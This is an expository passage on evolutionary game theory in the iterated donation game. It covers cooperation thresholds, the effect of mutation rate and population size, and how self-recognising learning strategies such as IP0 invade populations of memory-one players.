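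Stewart and Plotkin used this shift to explain how cooperation can cause its own collapse when payoffs also evolve. They let mutants change their own benefit b and cost c along the line b = 1.25c + 1.75, starting from b = 3 and c = 1. In a cooperative population, selection favours a larger b − c, which on this line also means a larger c. By the time c reaches 7, mutual cooperation gives each player 3.5 instead of 2, but b/c has fallen from 3 to 1.5. Defectors took over in the simulations, and average payoffs often fell even though cooperation had become more rewarding. Cooperation survived if b could increase while c stayed fixed.

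### What the robustness proof assumes

Stewart and Plotkin's result for generous ZD strategies under weak selection depends on several conditions:

- Each pair plays an endless game without discounting.
- Residents earn exactly R from one another. If players err once in a hundred moves, two users of GTFT with q = 2/7 earn only about 1.93 when R is 2, so a mutant that recovers from mistakes better could earn more from its own kind.
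- Everyone plays everyone else, and strategies spread by imitation.
- Only one kind of mutant is present at a time.
- Two players can't average more than R, which follows from 2R > T + S.
- The average payoff between any two types stays the same as the mutants become more common.
- Players cannot recognise one another's types and change their behaviour accordingly.

The proof covers mutants with longer memories, since they can't average more than R from one another either. But it doesn't cover a mutant that recognises types and treats residents differently as its own kind becomes more common. Such a mutant could cooperate with everyone while rare, earning R like the residents. Once its kind exceeded a share 1/(1 + χ) of the population, or one third for χ = 2, it could start defecting against residents while still cooperating with its own kind. In each game between the two types, the resident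 would lose χ times as much as the mutant, so above this share residents would earn less than mutants overall. The mutant would never be at a disadvantage and would eventually gain an advantage, so its fixation probability would be above 1/N against any generous ZD strategy. A memory-one player can't do this, because it uses the same four probabilities against everyone.

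## How profitable must cooperation be for it to evolve?

In a long donation game, cooperation can be an equilibrium at any benefit-to-cost ratio above 1. Yet in most simulations before 2023, populations cooperated at high rates only when the ratio exceeded about 2. Much of this gap came from two modelling choices, small populations and very rare mutation. In populations of 1,000 or more whose players often try random strategies, cooperation has since evolved at ratios as low as 1.003.

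### Equilibrium and evolution

TFT is a partner strategy at any benefit-to-cost ratio b/c above 1. GTFT is one only if it forgives a smaller share of defections than 1 − c/b, and WSLS only if b > 2c. ALLD is also an equilibrium at every ratio, so whether a population cooperates depends on how quickly it escapes from defection and how long it then keeps cooperating.

Hilbe and colleagues explain that a higher b/c enlarges both the set of partner strategies and the region from which evolution leads towards them. For reactive strategies, the partners lie on the p = 1 edge of the square of strategies, from q = 0 up to 1 − c/b. Wherever r is greater than c/b, selection favours mutants that cooperate more than the residents, which raises p and q and can carry the population to the p = 1 edge. This region is a triangle with TFT at one corner and an area of (1 − c/b)²/2. Outside it, selection lowers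 both p and q.

| b/c | Share of the p = 1 edge made up of partners | Share of the square where selection favours more cooperation | Share of memory-one strategies with p1 = 1 that are partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 0.4% | 4% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 6% | 21% |
| 2 | 50% | 12.5% | 46% |
| 3 | 67% | 22% | 71% |
| 4 | 75% | 28% | 80% |

Raising b/c from 1.5 to 3 doubles the range of reactive partners and quadruples the area of the triangle. When b/c is 1.1, a random reactive mutant has about a 1 in 240 chance of falling inside the triangle.

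### Simulations with rare mutation

Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations of 50 players with reactive strategies, setting c = 1 and varying b from 1 to 4. Each run began with ALLD and tested ten million random mutants, one at a time. A reactive strategy is a rival if q = 0. They recorded how often the residents' strategy was within 0.1 of a partner or a rival. At b/c = 3, the area near partners covers about 7 per cent of the square of reactive strategies, and the area near rivals covers 10 per cent. Populations spent a disproportionate share of their time in these two areas, favouring partners when b/c was high and rivals when it was low.

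Larger populations and rarer errors also favoured partners in simulations with 2 to 64 players and error rates from 0.01 to 10 per cent. Hilbe and colleagues found the same trends among memory-one players who expected to play 200 rounds. When the game was shortened to a few rounds, rivals did better because partner strategies no longer existed.

Population size changes how much a player gains by making others worse off, though it doesn't change which strategies are partners. Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, and two players who use GTFT with q = 1/3 share a population with one defector. The defector earns 1 per round. Each GTFT player earns 2 from the other and loses 1/3 against the defector, for an average of 0.83, so imitation favours the defector. In a population of 50 with one defector, the GTFT players would average 1.95, while the defector would still earn 1.

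Errors reduce cooperation most when b/c is low, because players can then forgive very little. If two reactive players forgive as much as the threshold allows, their degree of reciprocity, after accounting for errors, is c/b, and they defect in a fraction ε/(1 − c/b) of their moves. With an error rate ε of 1 per cent, they defect 1.5 per cent of the time at b/c = 3 and 11 per cent at b/c = 1.1. The figure reaches 50 per cent at a ratio of about 1.02, below which even TFT can't make cooperation worthwhile.

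Baek and colleagues asked how much it helps to remember one's own last move. They simulated 100 players with a 1 per cent error rate and rare mutation. When players could use only the four deterministic reactive strategies, ALLD was the most common at every cost of cooperation. A single TFT player has no advantage over defectors until a second appears, but a single mutant has an immediate advantage when ALLC invades TFT and when ALLD invades ALLC.

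Reactive players who can randomise have access to GTFT, which can keep cooperation going for a long time if cooperation is cheap. To compare all the stochastic strategies, Baek and colleagues calculated which one weak selection favours most. For a strategy p, they averaged

π(p, p) + π(p, q) − π(q, p) − π(q, q)

over every possible strategy q, where π(p, q) is the payoff of p against q. Among reactive strategies, the one with the highest average was generous only when b/c was above 4. Between 2.5 and 4, the winner defected after cooperation and occasionally cooperated after defection. Below 2.5, ALLD won.

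For memory-one players, a variant of WSLS remained the most favoured strategy down to a b/c of about 2.2. By this measure, the extra memory helps most when b/c is between about 2.2 and 4.

The threshold was similar in populations limited to the sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies. In one example, raising the cost of cooperation reduced the use of WSLS from 26 to 8 per cent and increased the use of ALLD from 11 to 27 per cent. ALLD became the most common strategy as b/c fell towards 2. When the cost was low, deterministic players cooperated more than memory-one players who could randomise. Baek and colleagues explain that randomising players often settled on imperfect versions of WSLS that took longer to recover from mistakes.

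At intermediate costs, weak selection favoured the memory-one strategy (0, 1, 0, 0), which cooperates only after a round in which it cooperated and the other player defected. Two players who use it cooperate in a quarter of their moves, because one mistaken cooperation can start a long run in which one player keeps cooperating and the other keeps defecting. Almost any other opponent soon ends such a run by cooperating, and the strategy then returns to defection. It therefore plays like ALLD against nearly every strategy except itself, which Baek and colleagues compare to a rudimentary form of kin recognition.

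ALLD could easily invade this population, because a defector earns b/3 against (0, 1, 0, 0) while the residents earn only (b − c)/4 from one another. But a mutant drawn at random from all memory-one strategies is almost never exactly ALLD. The mutants that arise therefore partly determine how long a strategy lasts, and how long cooperation lasts more generally.

### Why rare mutation can favour defection

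In *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) studied a model with just three strategies: ALLD, GTFT and ALLC. If players have only ALLD and GTFT, a large population with rare mutation cooperates almost all the time, provided that q is below (b − c)/(b + c). If ALLC is added, a sufficiently large population instead spends almost all its time in defection, however high b/c is.

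A large population can leave GTFT much more easily than ALLD. A GTFT mutant among defectors earns less than they do until its strategy becomes common, so its chance of taking over falls exponentially with population size N. For c/b = 0.7, q = 0.1 and a selection strength of 10, the exponential term in this chance is about 10⁻⁴ with 100 players and less than 10⁻³⁹ with 1,000. An ALLC mutant among GTFT players is neutral, so it takes over with probability 1/N, and ALLD can then invade.

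This model makes defection look harder to escape than it is because it leaves out TFT, which loses almost nothing to defectors. When players can use any memory-one strategy, large populations escape defection sooner than small ones. But the model shows that a larger population is not enough to protect cooperation if GTFT players can drift into ALLC unopposed.

### What frequent mutation changes

Researchers had assumed rare mutation mainly because it lets them use the formula for the fixation probability, which makes simulations much faster. Tkadlec and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that people try new strategies far more often than this assumption allows. In their simulations, each player adopted a random strategy with probability u at every update, and otherwise compared payoffs with another player.

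When mutation was rare, players cooperated little if b/c was below 2. When mutation was frequent, populations of 100 cooperated at high rates even when b/c was below 2. The best mutation rates for cooperation were between 0.01 and 0.03 for reactive players and between 0.03 and 0.05 for memory-one players. Deterministic players who remembered two rounds showed the same pattern.

Cooperation was highest at intermediate mutation rates. When every update was random (u = 1), reactive players cooperated half the time. As u fell, cooperation first dropped towards zero, because defectors do best in a random mixture of strategies and selection could now favour them. Cooperation rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent around u = 0.1, but had collapsed again by about u = 0.0001.

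The three-strategy model shows why intermediate mutation rates help cooperation evolve. With c/b = 0.7 and q = 0.1, GTFT players earn more than defectors once they make up about 26 per cent of the population. When mutation is rare, GTFT players appear one at a time, and each usually disappears before the next arrives. More frequent mutation keeps adding GTFT players, so their share is more likely to pass the threshold by chance.

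Mutation also keeps a few defectors in a cooperative population, and these defectors exploit ALLC more than GTFT. If two of the 100 players are defectors, then at the selection strength of 10 used in the simulations, an ALLC player who compares payoffs with a GTFT player is about 14 per cent more likely to switch than a GTFT player who compares payoffs with an ALLC player. ALLC and GTFT are then no longer neutral relative to each other, and selection opposes the drift towards ALLC.

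To check that ALLC caused the collapse of cooperation, Tkadlec and colleagues replaced it with a second copy of ALLD. Two thirds of mutants were now defectors, yet populations cooperated at high rates even when mutation was very rare.

Variation that players could not pass on also raised cooperation, though generally by less. Players sometimes used a random strategy in a game, but others copied only their usual one. In the three-strategy model with c/b = 0.7, this variation never raised cooperation above 50 per cent. A few players using random strategies can thus protect GTFT by making ALLC less profitable, but when c/b is high, populations also seem to need new strategies that others can copy.

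Mutation does little to increase cooperation where it is already common. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, which also simulated 100 players, found a cooperation rate of 82.5 per cent without mutation and 79.4 per cent with a mutation rate of 0.05. Tkadlec and colleagues suggest that several earlier studies missed the benefit of mutation because they used payoffs that favoured cooperation from the start.

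### Larger populations

In those simulations every player met every other, which made large populations slow to study. Nowak instead had each player choose one partner per generation, so players took part in two games on average. This made it practical to simulate up to 100,000 players.

Populations of 100 players with a mutation rate of 0.0001 stayed at low payoffs in many prisoner's dilemmas. With 1,000 players and a rate of 0.01, populations using memory-one strategies reached the maximum payoff in every prisoner's dilemma Nowak tried. The hardest donation game among these had a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 1.125. Some of the games had T + S > 2R, which means two players earn the most by taking turns exploiting each other, and the players learned to do so.

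Nowak then studied donation games with even smaller gains from cooperation. Populations of 1,000 and 10,000 cooperated at high rates up to c/b = 0.997, though the larger ones did better as the cost rose. Cooperation collapsed between 0.997 and 0.998.

To see how large populations managed this, Nowak measured the lengths of cooperative and defecting phases at c/b = 0.95. A cooperative phase began when the cooperation rate rose above 90 per cent and ended when it fell below 70 per cent. A defecting phase began when the rate fell below 10 per cent and ended when it rose above 30 per cent.

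When mutation was very rare, phases of defection lasted about 80,000 generations in populations of 1,000 and about 270,000 in populations of 100. The defectors remained until mutation produced enough players with strategies close to TFT. At a mutation rate of about 0.005, these phases lasted only a few hundred generations.

Among 100 players, more mutation always shortened cooperative phases, but among 1,000, the phases were longest at a mutation rate of about 0.0003. They then lasted roughly 50,000 generations, 2.5 times as long as under very rare mutation. Nowak attributes the longer phases to the mixture of strategies in a large population, which slows the drift towards ALLC.

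Faster escape from defection seems to matter more than longer cooperation. Mutation shortened defecting phases by a factor of more than 100, while it made cooperative phases 2.5 times as long. In populations of 100, faster escape may account for the whole benefit at this cost, since mutation shortened cooperative phases there instead of lengthening them.

### What remains of the threshold

A ratio of 2 is therefore close to the minimum for cooperation to evolve among memory-one players in populations of about 100 with rare mutation, uniformly random mutants and an error rate of 1 per cent, but it is not a general minimum. Population size and mutation rate explain much of the difference between Nowak's results and the newer ones, but Nowak's model also favoured cooperation in other ways.

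One was the choice of mutants, whose four probabilities each had a one-in-three chance of taking the lowest possible value and a one-in-three chance of taking the highest. About one mutant in 55 was therefore within 0.1 of TFT in every probability, compared with one in 10,000 if mutants were uniformly random. Without this bias, few games reached the maximum payoff in the time allowed. Tkadlec and colleagues found cooperation with uniformly random mutants in much longer simulations, so the bias may partly just speed up the search.

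Cooperation is less likely to evolve when mutation is restricted. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, found less cooperation when a resident strategy could mutate into only some of the other strategies. Stewart and Plotkin found that cooperation evolved less readily when mutants resembled the residents. People who adjust their behaviour a little at a time may therefore need a higher b/c to cooperate than people who try very different strategies.

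Low error rates also helped. Nowak kept every probability between 0.0001 and 0.9999, and when this margin rose to about 0.01, payoffs in some games, especially prisoner's dilemmas, fell short of the maximum. Baek and colleagues had already found that mutants with extreme probabilities raised cooperation only slightly at an error rate of 1 per cent, but much more at 0.01 per cent. Their populations had only 100 players and rare mutation, so part of the improvement does not depend on large populations or frequent mutation. Those two factors still matter, because even with the same biased mutants and low error rate, Nowak's small populations often failed to cooperate.

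Selection must be neither too weak nor too strong for cooperation to evolve. Cooperative strategies gain no advantage if payoffs barely affect whom players copy, but a defecting population can rarely reach the point where cooperation is profitable if players almost never copy anyone who earns less. At c/b = 0.95 and the strongest selection Nowak tested, populations of 100 cooperated at most about 15 per cent of the time. Populations of 1,000 could still cooperate almost fully, but only within a narrow range of high mutation rates.

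The population also has to be larger when b/c is closer to 1. With b = 1 and c = 0.99, mutual cooperation earns each player only 0.01 per round, while a player facing a cooperator gains another 0.99 by defecting. Stronger selection magnifies both gains equally. At a selection strength of 10, Nowak found no lasting cooperation in this game with fewer than about 2,500 players, but populations of 100,000 reached about 91 per cent of the maximum payoff. When b equals c, mutual cooperation earns no more than mutual defection, so reciprocity brings no benefit at any population size.

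## How does a learning player invade a population of memory-one players?

A learning player keeps a separate record of its games with each opponent, so it can cooperate with other learners and treat the residents differently. Stewart and Plotkin's robustness proof doesn't cover this type of mutant, which cooperates with everyone while rare and stops cooperating with the residents once learners are common enough.

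*The Art of War* (Lee, Harper and Fryer, 2015) turned this idea into a working strategy called an information player, the first version of which is IP0. In simulations with noise, a single IP0 player was more likely than a neutral mutant to take over a population playing any of the memory-one strategies in the paper's main comparison.

### Thirty learners among a hundred players

This example is a new calculation, not a result from Lee and colleagues. It assumes that nobody makes mistakes and that learners recognise one another without losing any payoff. Let b = 3 and c = 1, and suppose that m of 100 players are learners and the rest use GTFT with q = 1/3.

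If the learners cooperate with everyone, all players earn 2 per round. Neither type has an advantage, and the number of learners changes only by chance. If the learners defect against residents, each of these games gives the learner bq = 1 and the resident −cq = −1/3. Players of the same type still earn 2 from one another. Averaged over the 99 other players, the payoffs are

learner: [2(m − 1) + (100 − m)]/99,

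resident: [2(99 − m) − m/3]/99.

The learner's payoff minus the resident's is (10m/3 − 100)/99, which is positive when m is greater than 30.

| Learners | Learner's payoff if learners defect against residents | Resident's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.76 |
| 30 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 50 | 1.49 | 0.82 |
| 70 | 1.70 | 0.35 |
| 90 | 1.90 | −0.12 |

The learners should therefore cooperate with residents until there are 30 learners and defect after that. If a learner cooperates with a resident in a share x of rounds, the learner earns 1 + x and the resident earns 7x/3 − 1/3. Both payoffs are linear in x, so the learners' relative payoff is always highest when they either never cooperate with residents (x = 0) or always do (x = 1).

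Defection lowers everyone's payoff at first. With 31 learners, the averages fall from 2 to 1.30 for learners and 1.27 for residents. A learner that maximized only its own payoff would keep cooperating, because cooperation is the best response to GTFT. But players copy those who earn more than they do, so a strategy can spread even if it lowers its own payoff, as long as it lowers the residents' payoff more. After the learners take over, everyone earns 2 again.

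A single neutral mutant has a 1 in 31 chance of reaching 31 copies before it dies out. Selection then favours the learners. With a selection strength of 1, the formula for the fixation probability gives 2.7 per cent, or 2.7 times the neutral value. With a strength of 0.01, it gives about 1.2 times the neutral value. The fixation probability can't exceed 1 in 31, however strong selection is.

The next table compares the learner with three simpler mutants in the same population. The conditional defector, which Adami and Hintze proposed, recognises its own kind and always defects against everyone else.

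| Mutant | Copies needed to out-earn GTFT | Payoff before then | Fixation relative to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | Never does | Same as residents | 1 |
| ALLD | 74 | Lower | Practically 0 |
| Conditional defector | 31 | Lower | Practically 0 |
| Learner that switches at 30 | 31 | Same as residents | 2.7 |

Recognition reduces the number of copies a defector needs from 74 to 31, but a single conditional defector would almost never reach 31 copies because selection disfavors it from the start. The learner avoids this disadvantage by cooperating with residents until defection yields a higher payoff.

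*Efficiency in evolutionary games* made an earlier argument for recognition, in populations stuck at a low payoff. A mutant gives a signal, the "secret handshake", that doesn't reduce its payoff. It protects itself against residents, who don't give the signal, and reaches a higher-payoff equilibrium with players who do. This would work in a population of ALLD players, where two learners can earn 2 from each other while the residents earn nothing. The GTFT residents in the example already earn 2, so the learners can't outdo them by cooperating better and gain only by reducing the residents' payoff.

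### When to stop cooperating

The right moment to switch depends on the residents' strategy. The table shows this for a large population without mistakes, again with b = 3 and c = 1.

| Residents | Best treatment while learners are rare | Learner's initial advantage | Share of learners above which defection is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | Defect | 1 | 0% |
| ALLD | Defect | 0 | 0% |
| TFT | Cooperate | 0 | 50% |
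| GTFT with q = 1/3 | Cooperate | 0 | 30% |
| Generous ZD with χ = 2 | Cooperate | 0 | 33% |
| WSLS | Cooperate | 0 | 17% |
| Extortioner with χ = 2 | Cooperate | 1.14 | 33% |

For the ZD strategies other than ALLC and ALLD, the threshold is again 1/(1 + χ). TFT has χ = 1, so a learner that withholds cooperation loses as much as the resident does, and learners must make up half the population before defection helps them. More generous residents bear a larger share of the loss, so defection starts to help learners when they make up a smaller fraction of the population.

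GTFT is a partner strategy, and the learners never earn more than R = 2 from it. But this limit doesn't protect the resident's own payoff or affect what learners earn from one another, and both payoffs matter in a population.

### Why memory helps in a population

The example is consistent with Press and Dyson's theorem that a longer memory brings no advantage against a single memory-one opponent. ALLC and ALLD use no memory, yet ALLC would earn the same 2 from each GTFT resident before the learners switch, and ALLD would earn the same 1 after they switch. More generally, the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Can I Afford to Remember Less Than You?* (2025) reports that under certain conditions a player can remember fewer rounds than its opponent and still do equally well.

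However, a memory-one player can't play ALLC against 30 opponents and ALLD against the other 69, as each of 31 learners does. A learner needs its longer memory to find out which type it is facing. If there are only two players, each has just one opponent, so this ability has no value.

Adami and Hintze resolved the apparent conflict in a similar way. They pointed out that a long-memory player can recognise its own kind from responses that a memory-one player would not produce.

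Using the conventional payoffs, they also calculated how much it would help the equalizer (0.99, 0.97, 0.02, 0.01) to recognize its own kind. The ordinary version always loses to ALLD in a large population. Both types earn 2 from an equalizer, but against a defector the equalizer earns 0.75 and another defector earns 1. A version that recognizes its copies by a visible tag can cooperate with them and earn 3 from each, so it outperforms ALLD once it makes up more than a fifth of the population.

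### How IP0 studies an opponent

IP0 can tell individual players apart and knows when a new player has replaced an old one, but it has no tags to rely on and must work out each player's strategy from its own games with that player.

For its first ten rounds with each opponent, IP0 ignores its payoff and chooses the moves that will give it the most information about the opponent's four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round. If k of the n responses it has seen to an outcome were cooperative, it estimates the probability for that outcome as (k + 1)/(n + 2). This estimate is 1/2 when there are no data and approaches the observed frequency as data accumulate.

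Before each move, IP0 calculates which choice is likely to lead to the outcome it has seen less often. Suppose both players have just cooperated, an outcome written CC, with IP0's move first. IP0 has seen three responses to CC, all cooperative, one response to DC, and none to CD or DD. It estimates that the opponent will cooperate with probability 4/5. Cooperating would lead to an outcome it has seen (4/5)·3 + (1/5)·0 = 2.4 times on average. Defecting would lead to one it has seen (4/5)·1 + (1/5)·0 = 0.8 times on average, so IP0 defects.

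If the two choices are equally informative, IP0 decides using the last bit of a hash of the game's history. The hash looks random but is always the same for the same history, so IP0 can predict exactly which move another IP0 player would make in the opponent's position, unless noise changes the move.

### How it recognises its own kind

After each round, IP0 compares the opponent's move with the one an IP0 player would have made. It multiplies the odds that the opponent is an IP0 player by

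(probability of this move from an IP0 player)/(probability of this move from a resident).

Suppose noise changes 5 per cent of moves and a resident is equally likely to cooperate or defect. A matching move multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 and a mismatch multiplies them by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, so one mismatch outweighs three matches.

IP0 uses a stricter test to decide whose moves it can use as evidence about the residents' strategy. During the probing rounds, it counts an opponent as a confirmed resident only if the chance of noise producing at least that many mismatches is 1 per cent or less. With 5 per cent noise, this takes two mismatches in the first three rounds or four in ten. IP0 then combines its records of all confirmed residents, including those that have since been replaced, because ten rounds with one opponent reveal little about four probabilities. Ten rounds with each of 99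 residents provide hundreds of observations. Combining the records only makes sense if all the residents use the same strategy, which IP0 assumes.

IP0 keeps trying to recognise other learners after the probing rounds. It cooperates with every player it classifies as another IP0, but that player may have mistaken it for a resident and may be defecting against it. IP0 therefore assumes that another learner has either recognised it and always cooperates, or misclassified it and treats it as a resident. It also assumes a 1 per cent chance per round that the other learner switches from one to the other, so two learners can still recognise each other after one makes an early mistake.

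Lee and colleagues tested how well ten probing rounds distinguish residents from learners when noise changes 5 per cent of moves. IP0 identified ALLC and ALLD players perfectly. The hardest strategy to identify was a generous ZD strategy (ZDR). A lone IP0 player could confidently identify about 97 of 99 ZDR residents while still having a 90 per cent chance of recognising a new IP0 player.

They also measured the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen learner looks more like a learner than a randomly chosen ZDR player does. A value of 100 per cent means perfect separation, and 50 per cent is no better than guessing. Without noise, IP0 reached 100 per cent after three rounds. With up to 10 per cent noise, it scored between 87 and 98 per cent after three rounds, and at the highest noise level it exceeded 97 per cent after ten rounds.

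### How it chooses a reply

To estimate the number of learners in the population, IP0 adds up the probabilities that each of the other players is an IP0 and adds one for itself. It then looks for the memory-one strategy q that maximises

[(N − m)·S(q, p) − m·S(p, q)]/(N − 1),

where m is the estimated number of learners, p is the residents' estimated strategy, and S(q, p) is the long-run payoff of q against p. The first term is what a learner earns from residents, and the second is what a resident earns from learners. Payoffs between players of the same type don't appear because the reply doesn't affect them.

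As m grows, the most important factor shifts from the learner's own payoff to reducing the residents' payoff. For the GTFT residents in the example, the expression changes from favouring cooperation to favouring defection at exactly m = 30. IP0 finds this threshold from its estimates, without having it programmed in, and updates its reply as the game continues. When an IP0 player switches, it switches simultaneously against every player it considers a resident.

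Each IP0 player makes these calculations independently. Learners don't share information or inherit their parents' records, so they may disagree about how many learners there are and when to switch. A newborn learner must probe every player from scratch, including the other learners.

### What happened in the simulations

Lee and colleagues ran at least 10,000 simulations for each pair of strategies, each starting with one invader among 99 residents and ending when one type died out. In each generation, every player made one move against every other player in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and noise reversed 5 per cent of moves. The imitation rule used players' average payoffs from that generation and a selection strength of 1.

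The table gives fixation probabilities relative to the neutral value of 1 per cent, so a ratio of 58.1 means the invader took over in about 58 per cent of runs. The generous ZD strategy and the extortioner both have χ = 2, which Lee and colleagues write as 1/2 because they define χ as the inverse.

| Residents | IP0 | Best other invader |
|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 58.1 | 59.4 (ALLD) |
| ALLD | 5.5 | 3.7 (TFT) |
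| TFT | 43.6 | 49.5 (ALLC) |
| WSLS | 1.96 | 0.05 (ALLD) |
| Generous ZD | 16.3 | 21.1 (ALLC) |
| Extortioner | 51.0 | 54.8 (ALLC) |

IP0 always did better than a neutral mutant, but a simple memory-one strategy invaded four of the six populations slightly more often than IP0 did. In these four, the right fixed strategy has an advantage from the start, while IP0 first gathers information for ten rounds. With 5 per cent noise, for example, TFT residents earn an average of only 1 from one another in the long run, while ALLC, which tries to cooperate every time, earns about 1.76 against them. Both ALLC and IP0 can benefit from this without recognising other players.

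IP0 has an advantage because it can find a good reply to each type of resident. ALLD invades ALLC but never took over from TFT. ALLC invades TFT more often than IP0 does, but it never took over from ALLD. ALLC can also replace generous ZD players, but a single ALLD mutant then has a 59 per cent chance of taking over.

WSLS was the hardest population to invade. A lone IP0 player can do no better than the residents in the long run, so it depends on chance to spread until there are enough learners to benefit from defecting. Even so, IP0 took over about twice as often as a neutral mutant would have, while no memory-one strategy took over more than 0.05 times as often as a neutral mutant.

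A lone learner among ALLD players also has no advantage, since it has nobody to cooperate with and loses payoff whenever it cooperates to gain information. This changes when there is a second learner to cooperate with. When Lee and colleagues started with ten IP0 players instead of one, the learners took over about half the time, compared with 10 per cent for ten neutral mutants.

None of the six memory-one strategies took over an IP0 population in these simulations, whereas a neutral mutant would have succeeded about 100 times in 10,000 attempts. Learners earn nearly the full reward from one another, and they choose the reply that most increases their payoff relative to an invader's. Lee and colleagues report similar results for populations of about 30 or more, for the conventional payoffs, and for a different selection rule in which players reproduce in proportion to their payoffs.

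Under other conditions, with 40 players and 1 per cent noise, TFT took over from IP0 once in 10,017 runs. A neutral mutant would have done so about 250 times, so IP0 was still robust against TFT by the usual definition. TFT never succeeded at the same noise level in populations of 100.

Lower noise also made TFT harder for IP0 to invade, because cooperation between TFT players breaks down more slowly. IP0's fixation probability was 8 times the neutral value at 1 per cent noise, compared with 43.6 times at 5 per cent. The gap between the TFT players' cooperation rate and one half takes about 34 rounds to halve at 1 per cent noise, but about 7 at 5 per cent. If a new player replaces an old one in every generation, two players in a population of 100 meet for about 50 rounds on average. At 1 per cent noise, many TFT pairs would therefore still cooperate well when one player is replaced.

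### What recognition costs

The worked example assumed that learners lose no payoff to recognition, but IP0 does lose some because it defects during the probing rounds. Lee, Harper and Fryer (2014) report in the preprint of *The Art of War* that without noise, IP0 took over GTFT populations only 0.8 times as often as a neutral mutant. GTFT could not invade IP0 either. The comparable figure in the worked example was 2.7, although their GTFT players may have used a different level of forgiveness. Ten probing rounds would be a fifth of a 50-round relationship, so even a small loss in each could remove the learner's advantage.

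To measure the possible benefit without this loss, Lee and colleagues simulated a player called ConSwitch, which identifies its own kind by tags instead of probing and switches its treatment of residents at the right time. Without noise, it invaded the generous ZD population at about 1.6 times the neutral rate according to the paper's text, or twice the neutral rate according to a figure caption, which is based on 20 successes in 1,000 runs. The fixation formula gives about 2.5 times the neutral rate if learners always receive their long-run payoffs. Twenty successes are too few to distinguish reliably between these values, but all three are above neutral.

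Without noise, IP0 itself did better than neutral against generous ZD players only when χ was 1.25 or less in the notation used here, which makes those players less generous and closer to TFT. Lee and colleagues later say that IP0 can always invade robust generous ZD populations even without noise, but this is a stronger claim than their results support. The strategy in their main table has χ = 2, and IP0 succeeded against it only with noise.

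Noise helps learners because it harms the residents more. Suppose that 5 per cent of moves go wrong in the worked example. GTFT residents then earn 1.75 from one another, while a learner who tries to cooperate every time earns 1.81 from them and 1.90 from other learners. This gives learners a small advantage from the start, and defecting against residents becomes the better choice at 25 learners instead of 30. With free recognition and long-run payoffs, the learners' fixation probability rises from 2.7 to about 6 times the neutral value. Lee and colleagues found that 1 per cent noise was enough for IP0 to do better than neutral against generous ZD residents at every value of χ they tested.

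These results are consistent with Stewart and Plotkin's proof, which assumes weak selection, no noise and no recognition. The simulated generous strategy was also slightly outside the range the proof covers for 100 players, since its χ of 2 exceeds the limit of 1.97. But generous strategies would not be robust against a learner with free recognition, even if all the other conditions held.

### Handshakes that evolved

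Lee and colleagues designed IP0 to recognise its own kind. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, found that recognition can also arise without being designed. They used an evolutionary algorithm to train small programs with up to 16 internal states. The programs started as half of a population and had to take over from many different opponents. Two of the three programs developed a handshake, an opening sequence of moves that lets a program recognise copies of itself. One cooperated twice, defected once, and then cooperated only if the opponent had made the same moves.

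Knight and colleagues then tested all pairs of 164 strategies in populations of 2 to 14 players. Strategies with handshakes resisted invasion best. In populations of 14, the two trained programs survived invasion by a lone mutant 99.7 and 99.5 per cent of the time, averaged over all opponents. A human-designed strategy with a similar handshake survived 99.8 per cent of the time. Against a neutral mutant, residents would survive 92.9 per cent of the time.

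The same strategies were less successful as invaders. In populations of 14 players, the two trained programs ranked 46th and 30th, and the designed strategy ranked 23rd. A program trained to earn high payoffs in tournaments ranked first. It took over the population 21 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a neutral mutant. The best invaders usually didn't defect first. A handshake that distinguishes a player from ordinary cooperators needs at least one defection. That defection can provoke the residents to retaliate, and it doesn't help when there are no copies of the player to recognise.

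Knight and colleagues suggest that a player who knew the makeup of the population should use a good invading strategy while it is rare and adopt a handshake only once its numbers pass a threshold. IP0 partly does this, because it changes how it treats residents as learners become more common. But it probes every new opponent from the first round to recognise other learners, which lowers its payoff even when it is the only learner.

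## When does the learner's advantage disappear?

In the worked example, at least 31 of the 100 players must be learners before learners can out-earn GTFT residents, and until then they spread only by chance. A small loss of payoff during this period can stop them. The size of the loss depends on how long players stay together, how the residents respond to a defection, and how many players there are. The advantage can also disappear later if players stop comparing payoffs within the population or if residents learn to imitate the learners' signal.

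### Long relationships and cheap probing

Without mistakes, learners can't recognise one another among GTFT players unless they defect at least once. With b = 3, c = 1 and q = 1/3, a learner gains 1 by defecting as a probe, then loses 2 on average because the resident defects in response with probability 2/3. The learner's net loss per probe is 1, however long the relationship lasts. The resident loses 7/3, but each resident meets a lone learner in only one of its 99 games.

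The next table adds this cost to the worked example. It assumes two probing defections per relationship, a selection strength of 1, and that learners who meet each other probe in the same rounds.

| Rounds per relationship | Learner's loss per round against a resident | Fixation relative to neutral |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
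| 10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The learner breaks even at about three probing defections in every 50 rounds. This roughly matches the simulations by Lee and colleagues, in which IP0 invaded GTFT at 0.8 times the neutral rate without noise, although IP0 spaces its probes less evenly.

A learner that can't tell its opponents apart doesn't benefit from a long game, because it has to treat learners and residents alike and so can do no better than some fixed strategy.

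How much a learner loses by probing also depends on how forgiving the residents are. Against GTFT, the loss is b(1 − q) − c, which is 2 for TFT (q = 0) and falls to zero when q reaches its maximum of 2/3. Against Grim, a single probe ends cooperation for good, so learners who probe would earn almost nothing from Grim players, while Grim players would earn 2 from one another.

Knight and colleagues' simulations of 164 strategies support this. In populations of 14, no lone mutant replaced Grim in more than 8 per cent of runs, close to the 7 per cent for a neutral mutant. When the researchers trained memory-one strategies to do well in evolving populations, the result was usually Grim. But their players made no mistakes, and with mistakes a Grim population would sustain little cooperation.

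### Small and large populations

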